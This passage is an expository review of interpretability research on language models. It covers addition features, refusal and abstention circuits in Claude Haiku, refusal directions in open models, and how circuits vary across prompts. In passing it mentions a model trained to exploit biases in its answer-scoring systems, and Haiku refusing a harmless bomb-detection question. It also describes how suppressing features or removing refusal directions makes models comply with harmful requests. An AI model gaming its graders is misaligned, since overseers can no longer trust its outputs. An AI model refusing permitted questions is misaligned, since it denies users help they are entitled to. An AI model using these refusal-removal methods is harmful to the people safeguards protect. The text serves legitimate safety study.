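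This supports a general claim much better than any single graph does, because the pattern of connections holds across the whole class, whose members are all known. But addition is an unusually favourable case. By the "=" sign, attention has already brought over information about both numbers, so most of the remaining computation happens at one token position, where virtual weights apply. The perturbation experiments also tested only 36 + 59 and a few related cases, so the causal evidence covers much less of the class than the grids do.

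Even here, the features may not be the only correct description. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues points out that other researchers have found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs show lookup tables instead, and the review suggests that transcoders can "shatter" a smooth geometric shape into many separate features. Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as largely compatible, with the features forming rough and precise versions of the same calculation, but they found important features that the trigonometric account doesn't cover. "Haiku adds by combining a rough size with a last digit" is therefore a safer general claim than "Haiku adds by looking up entries in a table".

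### The same feature in journal dates

All 10,000 prompts were written like "calc: 36+59=", a form people rarely use. Lindsey and colleagues found that the 6 + 9 feature also activates in some ordinary text with no visible addition. One example was a table of astronomical measurements with start and end times. The feature was active where a measurement had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the end time should be minute 45.

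Academic citations were a common case. One passage cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Haiku must then predict the year, 1995. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, which again adds a 9 and a 6. The graph for this citation contains five features also found in the graphs for simple sums, combined with features for journals founded around 1960 and in years ending in 0. Suppressing the 6 + 9 feature alone changed Haiku's prediction. Replacing it with a 9 + 9 feature changed the year from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

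The astronomical table and the citation share no wording or format with "36+59", so this is good evidence that Haiku reuses part of its addition circuit. But the evidence covers only a handful of passages, which the researchers found by looking at text where the feature was active. It therefore shows that the feature often means addition when it is active, but not that Haiku uses the feature whenever it has to add. The researchers also don't know how Haiku recognizes that a citation calls for addition and which numbers to add, and that step probably differs between citations and astronomical tables.

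A shared feature can play different roles in different prompts. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly answers 27. The graph contains features for 4 + 5, which by default push Haiku toward saying "9". On this prompt, other features represent that the expression has another step, and the 4 + 5 features also feed into the multiplication. Their direct effect on the output therefore favors a wrong answer, while their indirect effect helps produce the right one. Finding these features in the graphs of both "4+5=" and this expression would show that the prompts share them, but we would still have to trace their effects in each prompt.

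## Refusal: from one refused request to two hundred

Ameisen and colleagues could run every two-digit sum, but nobody can list every request a model should refuse. Any general account of refusal therefore rests on a sample. Lindsey and colleagues began with a single request, for Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, and then moved on to 200 harmful prompts.

### One advertisement

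Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both, because the mixture gives off toxic chloramine gas. Haiku usually begins its refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from the word "I" as a proxy for the decision to refuse.

The graph contains features for the dangers of mixing cleaning products. These feed into a chain of three feature groups, which represent a harmful request, the assistant's need to refuse, and saying "I" in a refusal. The boundaries between the groups are fuzzy. Features that recognize a human-assistant conversation also contribute. The assistant and refusal features inhibit another group, which represents an assistant warning a user. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training toward a standard refusal suppresses a warning that would otherwise be a suitable reply.

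They then suppressed one group at a time. Without the danger group, the refusal and warning groups both weakened and Haiku complied. It still added a warning later, because the suppression did not cover the chemicals' names in its own reply. Without the harmful-request group, Haiku no longer refused outright but wrote something closer to a public safety notice. Without the group for human and assistant, it opened with a warning.

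These results separate knowledge of the danger, classification of the request as harmful, and the form of the reply, which a refusal could have merged. They are good evidence for an existence claim. The paper's summary goes further and proposes that Haiku has a general-purpose "harmful requests" feature. It proposes that this feature formed during fine-tuning (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) by combining features for specific harms from pretraining (the initial training on a huge body of text).

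### Two hundred more graphs

To look beyond the one prompt, Lindsey and colleagues followed the global weights in both directions from a general harmful-request feature, using the TWERA correction for features that rarely occur together. Upstream they found features for particular harms, such as assassination, criminals and blackmail, which are not specific to conversations with an assistant. Downstream they found refusal features in deeper layers.

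TWERA leaves out attention. This matters for refusal because harmful-request features are often active on the line breaks after the user's message, while the words that make the request harmful come earlier.

Lindsey and colleagues then traced 200 varied prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should decline, and ranked features by their average influence across the graphs. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and these were also strongly connected to one another in the global weights. The features' output vectors fell into loose groups by meaning. The researchers take this as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

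This is a much broader sample than one advertisement. The ranking is also automatic, so it does not depend on whether a researcher finds each graph readable. But the paper does not give the share of prompts on which each feature mattered, and a feature that matters a little on every prompt can have the same average as one that matters a lot on a few.

Some important features will also rank low because they work through attention. In the 129-question study of harmful framing, the refusal feature lowered attention to the correct option. Anthropic found signs that the same feature helps Haiku avoid diagnosing users who list medical symptoms.

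### The missing harmless requests

The 200 graphs show what refusals have in common, but some of those features may be common to all conversations. Lindsey and colleagues do not report a comparable set of graphs for harmless requests. In this invented example, each figure is the share of prompts on which a feature is influential:

| Feature | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered | Harmless, refused |
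|---|---|---|---|
| User asking for something | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Illegal or violent topic | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Declining a request | 90% | 5% | 90% |

A ranking based only on refused harmful requests puts all three features near the top. Adding harmless requests that the model answers would distinguish the conversational feature, but the other two would still look alike. Separating harm from refusal requires harmless requests that the model refuses.

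SORRY-Bench does not include matching harmless prompts for comparison, so researchers have to borrow them from another dataset, where the topics and style may differ. A graph traced from the word "I" is also hard to compare with one for a helpful answer, which seldom starts with that word. One solution is to compare how often features are active instead of how much influence they have.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, made this kind of comparison in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They scored each sparse autoencoder feature by the share of refused harmful prompts on which it was active, minus the same share for answered harmless prompts. They also computed refusal directions, each of which is the model's average internal state on one set of prompts minus its average on another.

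In Gemma-2-9B, directions based on 32 refused harmful prompts and 32 answered harmless ones had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to a direction based on about 20,000 prompts. Directions based on wrongly refused harmless prompts and answered ones had a similarity of only about 0.10 to that same reference. The similarity was higher, 0.39, against a reference from a second dataset, and directions for wrongly refused prompts were less stable. Even so, the contrast between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones seems to capture harm more than refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suspect the same of the refusal directions in earlier research.

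The bleach experiments partly guard against this confusion, because suppressing the harmful-request group changed the reply while the knowledge of danger remained. But they cover only one prompt, and the several dozen features from the 200 graphs have no equivalent test.

### Did fine-tuning join the harms together?

Lindsey and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for their account of how the general feature arose. Features for particular harms, such as backdoors in software, are active mostly on text like that used in pretraining, and they feed into features that are active when a human makes a harmful request to an assistant. The researchers also found very few refusal features when they trained sets of features only on pretraining text.

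The evidence from training data is weak. A transcoder trained without conversations is unlikely to learn features for refusing requests, whether or not the model itself represents refusal. A better test would compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

Anthropic's 129 questions provide a small test of that kind. Unlike Haiku, the base model answered every question correctly despite the statements of harmful intent, so the behaviour appeared after pretraining. Anthropic leaves open whether fine-tuning built the mechanism or put an existing one to new use. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models refused fairly often, and take it as a sign that fine-tuning amplifies existing circuitry.

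Fine-tuning can tie an existing concept to the assistant's role. In a separate case study, Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the systems that score its answers. A feature for those biases was active on all 100 short messages in chat format, but on only one of them without the format. Refusal may have developed in a similar way, but the case study concerns a different behaviour in a specially trained model.

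### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Haiku also declines harmless questions when it does not know the answer. For this behaviour, Lindsey and colleagues did use a matched pair of prompts, one asking which sport Michael Batkin plays and the other asking the same about Michael Jordan. Without the chat format, Haiku completes a sentence about Batkin with an invented answer, pickleball, but in a chat it apologizes instead of answering.

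In the Batkin graph, the "can't answer" features outweigh features that push toward naming a sport. The "can't answer" features are on by default because features that are active in any conversation with an assistant activate them directly, and features for unfamiliar names increase their activation. On the Jordan question, the features for Jordan suppress the "can't answer" features with help from a group of "known answer" features.

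The perturbations mostly fit this account. The multiples in the table are relative to the features' normal activations.

| Question about | Change | Haiku's most likely first words |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I" (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "Known answer" group at 5× | "Chess" (51%), "I" (9%) |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" group at 20× | "I" (54%), "Basketball" (34%) |
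| Jordan | "Unknown name" group at 20× | "Basketball" (99%) |

The last row is surprising. The "unknown name" features promote "can't answer" in the Batkin graph, so amplifying them should have made Haiku decline the Jordan question, but the model broke down before it refused. Perhaps the features for Jordan still suppressed the "can't answer" group. Even the successful experiments needed activations far above normal, which is another sign that the account is incomplete.

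The circuit can also misfire. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the paper, Haiku responded that it could not confidently name one, and none of these features were active. The features therefore seem to track whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether Haiku can recall the particular fact.

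Matched pairs like these isolate the cause of a refusal better than the 200 graphs do, but the detailed evidence comes from only a few names. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also cites an earlier sparse autoencoder study that found similar features for known and unknown entities, which makes it less likely that the circuit is specific to these questions.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares this kind of refusal with refusing harmful requests, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts that pair each kind of refusal with control prompts. It reports that the two kinds share a commitment to refuse, and that features specific to each emerge sharply in the final layers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these experiments only added refusal directions to the control prompts. That leaves open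 whether ordinary refusals depend on those directions.

### A refusal with no visible cause

Refusals that look alike can have different causes. In an April 2025 update, Anthropic's researchers traced Haiku's refusal of a request for bomb-making instructions in which the word "bomb" was disguised. The researchers had planned to use the prompt as a baseline for another experiment, and expected the refusal to work as it did for a plainly worded request.

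Much of the graph looked the same, with features for bombs leading to features for harmful requests and then to "I". But the researchers found no features for *making* a bomb, which the plain request had activated. One "bomb" feature seemed to promote several harmful-request features, which made it an obvious candidate for the cause, but it was more active on a harmless question about how to detect a bomb, which Haiku answered. When the researchers set that feature aside and traced the early harmful-request features back, they found mostly error nodes.

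The graph still led to a useful prediction. The word "make" had little influence, so replacing it should not change the refusal. When the researchers replaced "make" with "detect" in the disguised request, Haiku refused the harmless version too, saying that it does not give advice about *creating* explosives. They speculate that the disguise resembles prompts Haiku learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature that represents disguised text. If they are right, Haiku has at least two routes to refusing requests about the same subject, and a sample of plainly worded requests would reveal only one of them.

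In the same investigation, some features had seemed specific to making bombs because nearly all the displayed examples were about that. But one of them was just as active on a question about "bomb" as slang and on computer code that used the word as a name. Comparisons with harmless text are therefore useful for labelling features as well as for ranking them.

### One direction or several

Research on refusal directions bears on whether the features from the 200 graphs form one mechanism. Arditi et al. (2024) reported that a single direction largely controls refusal in a range of open models. Adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it reduces refusals of harmful ones. If that account is right, we would expect the 200 graphs to converge on one representation.

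Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found more than one. They optimized directions specifically to control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, and found whole cones of them with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero,

where the b's are perpendicular vectors. Every direction in the cone should influence refusal, though the weakest ones worked less well as the researchers added dimensions.

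Perpendicular directions can still affect each other through the model's later layers. So the researchers also looked for pairs where removing one direction left the strength of the other unchanged in every layer, and found several. This is evidence for separate mechanisms, but an optimizer can find directions that control a model without the model relying on them much in ordinary use. To address this, they showed that changing a prompt's text can shift how strongly the model represents one of the independent directions. They acknowledge that optimizing all the directions toward the same target responses may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

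Joad and colleagues asked whether the refusal direction depends on the reason for refusing. They used 11 categories, including hate speech, crime, unqualified professional advice, questions too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as human. Directions for different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.95 or more for repeated estimates of the same category's direction. Yet adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse nearly every request, including harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. In Gemma, for example, the direction from requests that treat the model as human produced refusals that cited the model's limited abilities.

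The effects are similar partly because the interventions are strong, and all directions look alike once a model refuses everything. At a weaker setting, Llama's refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 44% to between 46% and 60%, depending on the category.

Removing directions showed more specialization. In Gemma, removing the direction computed from any one category changed at most 14% of refusals to harmful prompts, while removing one computed from all 11 categories changed 81%. Joad and colleagues propose a core of features that all the categories share and a longer tail of features specific to a few categories. That fits the loose groups in Haiku, but their method may exaggerate the core, because 10 of the 11 categories used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison. Any feature that happens to be rare in that pool would look related to refusal in all 10 categories.

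*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) gives further evidence of specialization in Gemma-2-9B. Removing the features most aligned with one of two refusal categories selectively reduced refusal in that category, and the two sets of features had different profiles across the model's layers.

How well a refusal direction transfers also depends on the language it comes from. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that refusal directions transfer well between languages in which a model has learned to refuse harmful requests. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik added. Directions from languages with even partial safety alignment transferred broadly, but those from strongly misaligned languages did not work reliably in any language.

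*Minionese* (2026) locates the problem earlier in the computation. In three models, the main refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in English and, less sharply, in other languages. In Qwen, the margin was 9.7 in English and 5.3 across the other languages. In the weakest group of languages, it was close to zero, because the models barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. An average over refused requests would miss this failure, since it leaves out the harmful requests that a model doesn't recognize.

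## When graphs differ between prompts: several mechanisms or one

Two attribution graphs for the same task rarely match. For example, Haiku's graphs for the plain and disguised bomb requests had much in common, but only the plain request activated features for making a bomb. A researcher comparing them has to work out whether the model handled the two prompts differently or the tracing method picked out different parts of the same computation.

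Most of the evidence on this question comes from an older kind of circuit, in which the nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers. An edge means that a later node reads what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Researchers usually find such a circuit by disabling the model's edges on a set of prompts and keeping only those that matter for the output.

The reasoning applies to feature graphs, but the numbers do not. Pruning an attribution graph also discards weak parts, and where two parts could do the same job, a small difference between prompts can decide which one survives. Feature graphs can also differ for other reasons, such as feature splitting. But they may reveal differences that circuits made of heads and MLP layers hide, because one edge in those circuits can carry different information on two prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues,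 2026) leaves open whether the two kinds of circuit vary in the same way.

### Overlap and transfer

Researchers usually measure how similar two circuits look by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two circuits have 10 edges each and share 5. Their overlap, the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges, is 5/15, or 0.33. How low that is depends on the size of the circuits. If each were a random share p of the model's edges, the expected overlap would be about p/(2 − p), which is 0.03 for circuits with 5% of the edges and 0.18 for circuits with 31%. A difference in size also limits the overlap, so a 10-edge circuit entirely inside a 20-edge one has an overlap of only 0.5.

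A transfer test measures what the circuits do. Researchers take the circuit found on prompts A, run the model on prompts B, and keep the normal activations only along the circuit's edges. Along every other edge they substitute activations from a corrupted prompt, which resembles the original but no longer calls for the same answer. The circuit's faithfulness is then

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

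where m measures the behaviour, for example as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and "empty" means that every edge carries corrupted activations. If the full model favours the right answer by 4, the empty circuit by 0 and the circuit under test by 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9.

In this invented example, both pairs of circuits have 10 edges each and share 5:

| | Interchangeable routes | Separate mechanisms |
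|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Circuit A on prompts A | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Circuit B on prompts B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Circuit A on prompts B | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Circuit B on prompts A | 0.91 | 0.15 |

With interchangeable routes, the model has two sets of five edges that can each complete the task, and the search happened to keep one set on prompts A and the other on prompts B. With separate mechanisms, each circuit's five distinct edges do something the other circuit can't. The overlap is the same in both cases, so only the last two rows distinguish them.

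### One task, several groups of circuits

The clearest case of circuits that vary with the prompt comes from indirect object identification, a standard test in which a model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with the name that appears only once, here "Mary". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt that a model got right.

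Franco and colleagues' method explains attention, which attribution graphs take as given. When a head attends strongly from one token to another, they look for a small set of contributions from earlier components whose removal would make that attention collapse. They call these contributions signals, and they trace the heads that sent them in the same way, back through the model. They do not trace how an MLP layer produced a signal, which is the part that attribution graphs cover best.

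The study used 15 wordings, with the names in two orders. In the order called ABBA, the name to be predicted comes first, as in the Mary and John sentence. In BABA, it comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The study measured the overlap between every pair of circuits and grouped similar ones automatically. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they fell into many smaller groups that followed the wording.

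This kind of grouping shows that the differences are systematic, but a search that has to choose between equivalent edges might also choose consistently for each template. The signals are better evidence that the mechanisms differ. In GPT-2 small, a well-known head in layer 9 copies the right name to the output for both orders, but the signals that direct it have a negative cosine similarity between the two groups. On a BABA prompt, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head responds to that mark. On an ABBA prompt, the right name is the first item, so the head instead relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

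Comparing only the heads would have missed this. However, a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. In a test on GPT-2 small, the descriptions fitted about 63% of the signals better than they fitted random text. Franco and colleagues did not test whether an ABBA circuit works on BABA prompts.

They also traced translated versions of the task in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. As in Haiku's antonym graphs, the languages shared much of the circuitry, but many signals were specific to one language. Circuits differed less between closely related languages, and the difference correlated with both syntactic distance (0.83) and genetic distance (0.88), though across only six pairs of languages.

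### Transfer between variants of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested on a large scale whether circuits transfer between variants of a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the kind of names used. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, as long as the model was reasonably accurate on the task. Every circuit contained the top 5% of the model's edges. They then tested each circuit on the other variants, and counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the noise estimated by resampling the test prompts.

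| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, so we can't safely assume that a circuit found on one form of a task explains another. But the totals depend heavily on entity binding, which had 17 of the 32 variants and supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. In this task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the contents of one box. Of the 35 pairs from the other three tasks, 15 transferred both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way.

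The variants of indirect object identification included the ABBA and BABA name orders. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs for this task transferred both ways, so the circuits for the two orders must have failed to transfer in at least one direction. This result and the signals that Franco and colleagues found make a good case that GPT-2 small uses partly different mechanisms for the two orders.

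Transfer in one direction is harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may be distinct but partly overlap. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three, as expected if adding three uses everything that adding two does and something more. Failures to transfer can also be mild or severe. In Qwen, a circuit found on prompts that asked about the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth.

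Overlap barely predicted transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Even with an overlap of 0.45, two circuits of equal size share about 62% of their edges, far more than chance would produce. Overlap was slightly more informative only at the extremes. For positions in the list of boxes, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 between neighbours but was 0.41 between the first and eighth, where transfer was also weaker.

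### A circuit that works everywhere can still mix mechanisms

Finding a single circuit that works on a pooled set of prompts doesn't settle whether those prompts share one mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this in Llama, where the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding and the circuit for entity binding had 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks clearly need different edges. Yet when they searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of both kinds of prompt, its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the specialized circuits on their own tasks.

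Of the edges in this mixed circuit, 28% appeared in both specialized circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. The search had put two mechanisms side by side in one circuit. The same could happen when researchers average features over many attribution graphs, as Lindsey and colleagues did for 200 refusals.

A possible remedy is to sort the prompts before looking for circuits. Rai and colleagues scored the importance of every edge on each prompt and clustered prompts with similar scores. For the seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction, the clusters largely separated the two variants. Circuits found from the clusters clearly covered different variants for four of the seven pairs, compared with two when the prompts were split at random. On pairs that transferred in one or both directions, the clusters were not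 consistently better than random ones. Clustering therefore seems good for finding obvious differences, but a failure to find clusters is little evidence against subtler ones.

### Circuits that look different and do the same thing

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the opposite situation, in which circuits differ but the computation stays the same. They had models continue a random sequence of words when part of it repeated, a task where the computation should not change. Given A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, the answer is D. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control that mixed them. They extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75.

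Most of the mismatch between circuits for rare and common words also appears between circuits for words in the same frequency band. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different bands overlapped by only 0.37 on average, and circuits from fresh samples of the same band overlapped by only 0.39. Across the five models, the gap between these two figures was at most 0.032. The gap was statistically reliable, so word frequency does affect which edges the search keeps, but low overlap between bands can make a model seem to have more specialized circuits than this small difference supports.

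To find out whether the remaining differences matter, they started from a core of edges that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. They added the edges specific to one condition and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others. Their transfer efficiency is

TE = (average gain on the other conditions) / (gain on the edges' own condition)

A TE of 1 means the added edges help equally everywhere, and a TE near 0 means they help only where the search found them. In Pythia-1.4b, the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, so TE was 0.97. The same number of random edges gained only 0.010. Across the five models and a second task, subject-verb agreement, TE ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, so the edges that looked specialized were mostly general-purpose.

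Transfer efficiency differs from a circuit's accuracy on new prompts. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words gave the right answer on 92% of prompts with more common words, but circuits found on common words did so on only 72% of prompts with rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the search kept more edges for rare words. Transfer can therefore fail in one direction even with a single mechanism, if one circuit is a more heavily pruned version of the other. This does not directly explain the 86 one-way pairs, because Rai and colleagues gave all their circuits the same number of edges. However, a fixed size can also remove more of what a difficult variant needs.

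Keeping only the edges that every circuit shares can be misleading. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges present in all five conditions recovered 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges present in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it, as they did in every model above 70 million parameters.

In another experiment, which did not depend on circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the model's internal state at the last token of a prompt from one frequency band and inserted it into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

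### A model trained to use two routes

High transfer is convincing only if the test can detect low transfer. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models that they knew had two mechanisms. Each prompt began with one of two cues. Under the first, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word after it. Under the second, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorized in training. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could have different answers.

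They trained ten models, and seven learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they checked that the two rules used different parts of the model. Disabling the attention heads in the upper three of the four layers had to impair copying but not recall of the memorized answers, and disabling the MLP layers there had to do the reverse. Six models passed.

On these six, the same procedure gave a very different result:

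| | Same route, new sample | Different routes |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Overlap expected from circuit size alone | | 0.141 |
| Transfer | 0.999 (ratio of accuracies) | −0.056 (transfer efficiency) |

Edges specific to one route did not help on the other, so the test can detect separate mechanisms. This makes the result for word frequency much more credible. But the control is an easy case, because the routes hardly overlap and the models have only four layers. A large model that uses two mechanisms at once, in varying proportions, would be harder to diagnose. The test could also miss a mechanism that uses the same edge at different positions in the text, because the search keeps or drops each edge at all positions together.

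### Three studies of subject-verb agreement

The evidence on subject-verb agreement seems mixed. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences written from several templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. They also found template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can list all the ways of phrasing the task.

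Near-zero overlap is much lower than any that Bayat Makou and colleagues found between word frequencies, so interchangeable edges are less likely to explain it. But Wu and colleagues offer little evidence on transfer. They describe one case where they patched a circuit from one sentence into another to encourage a plural verb, and the model favoured a singular verb instead.

They also tested models that other researchers had trained to have very few nonzero weights. This makes circuits smaller and might have forced the models to use one circuit for all templates. Overlap between templates did rise as the weights became sparser, but overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount, so the increase may only mean that the models were reusing the same parts for everything.

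Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found one small circuit in Pythia-1b and tried it on many kinds of sentence, without searching again each time. They used sentences with a second noun between subject and verb, such as "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". The final circuit has 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons detect whether the subject is plural, the head carries this information to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons there favour or oppose particular verb forms. Of the circuits discussed here, it is the closest to an attribution graph, because it consists mostly of individual units and the method for ranking them also holds the nonlinear steps fixed.

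They tested it by running the model on one sentence while replacing the circuit's activations with those from the paired sentence of the opposite grammatical number. Sufficiency is the share of the full change in the model's verb preference that this swap produces.

| Sentences | Sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Same template as in the search | 83% |
| With a relative clause about the subject | 89% |
| With no second noun | 78% |
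| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 82% |
| New subjects | 82% |
| New verbs | 85% |
| Adjective before the subject | 83% |
| Longer phrase between subject and verb | 88% |
| Adverb after the second noun | 42% |

The circuit accounted for the model's behaviour on nearly everything except sentences with an added adverb. In those sentences, a complete change of verb would have moved the model's preference from +3.70 to −3.87, but the swap moved it only to +0.56, so on average the model still slightly preferred the original form. The model's normal preference for the right verb was slightly stronger with the adverb than without it, so some other part of the model must have been responsible for much of the choice. Yao and colleagues suggest that the last eight neurons may be specific to verbs that come straight after a noun. If so, the model would detect a plural subject in the same way in both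 cases but use different neurons to choose the verb.

The adverb was one of six changes to the template. A team that tried only the other five would have reported a circuit that works on every variation, with sufficiency between 81% and 88%. Failures like this are easy to miss because they don't show up in the model's answers.

The circuit also transferred unevenly between templates. Activations from longer sentences reached a sufficiency of 85 to 93% in short sentences with no second noun, but activations from the short sentences reached only 53 to 59% in the longer ones. This is another example of one-way transfer where the short and longer sentences seem to share most of the mechanism.

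The three studies conflict less than they appear to. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one template and changed the nouns. Their agreement circuits in Pythia-1b, the model Yao and colleagues studied, overlapped by 0.73 across word frequencies and 0.78 within the same frequency, with a transfer efficiency of 0.96. New nouns also made almost no difference to the 18-neuron circuit, but some changes of template caused failures. Wu and colleagues used another model and drew a new circuit for every sentence, which shows how much the full set of edges changes but not whether an old circuit would still have worked. Yao and colleagues deliberately followed a single route and don't claim it is the model's whole mechanism for agreement. The circuit along that route can stay stable while the rest of the model's computation changes.

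### Rewording a judge's instructions

Developers often use language models as judges to grade other models' answers, and the grades can depend on the format of the question. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for such judgments in five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

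Circuits traced with reworded instructions overlapped the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped each other. Only renaming the labels of the prompt's fields reduced the overlap noticeably. Rewording therefore seems to have changed the circuits very little, which would have been hard to tell without the comparison between halves.

The output format did make a difference. Feldhus and colleagues compared the circuits Gemma-3-12B uses to judge whether sentences are grammatical when it answers with a rating and when it answers yes or no. Of the 17 attention heads in the two circuits, 3 appeared in both, 9 only in the rating circuit and 5 only in the yes-or-no circuit. They conclude that a common evaluator forms the judgment and separate branches turn it into the requested kind of answer. The prompts therefore share an early part of the computation and differ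 in a later one, which doesn't fit a simple choice between several mechanisms and one. The failure with adverbs may be similar.

In the two largest models, Feldhus and colleagues found largely the same components for different tasks, but the most important edges varied between halves of the data. They attribute this to the models having several equivalent pathways. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw a similar trend, with overlap between repeated samples falling from 0.79 in Pythia-70m to 0.39 in Pythia-1.4b. If this continues in larger models, low overlap between two graphs of a model like Haiku would be weak evidence that the model uses two mechanisms.

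### Which changes seem to matter

In these studies, the mechanism mostly stayed the same when prompts used new names, rarer words or reworded instructions. The clearest differences appeared when a change altered how the model had to find the relevant information or what it had to do with it, such as reversing the order of the names, asking about a later item in a list, putting an adverb before the verb or requesting another format. This pattern comes from a handful of studies and may not hold generally. In Pythia-160M, circuits grouped by surface wording, and nobody has shown whether those circuits transfer to one another.

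Varying only the entities in a prompt is a weak test of whether attribution graphs reflect a common mechanism. A common mechanism is plausible for the 97 Gemma graphs, which all came from capital-city questions of much the same form. Moving the city to a different place in the question or asking for the answer in another format would be more likely to reveal a second mechanism.

### A procedure for comparing two graphs

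To decide between several mechanisms and one, a researcher can work through four checks. Each needs some adaptation for attribution graphs.

1. **Measure how much graphs differ when nothing important has changed.** Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same template and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three samples, and at least five for models with a billion or more parameters. With attribution graphs, a set of prompts that differ only in their names can serve the same purpose. The choice of method matters too, since a steadier way of scoring edges raised the overlap between samples for Wu and colleagues or at least left it unchanged.

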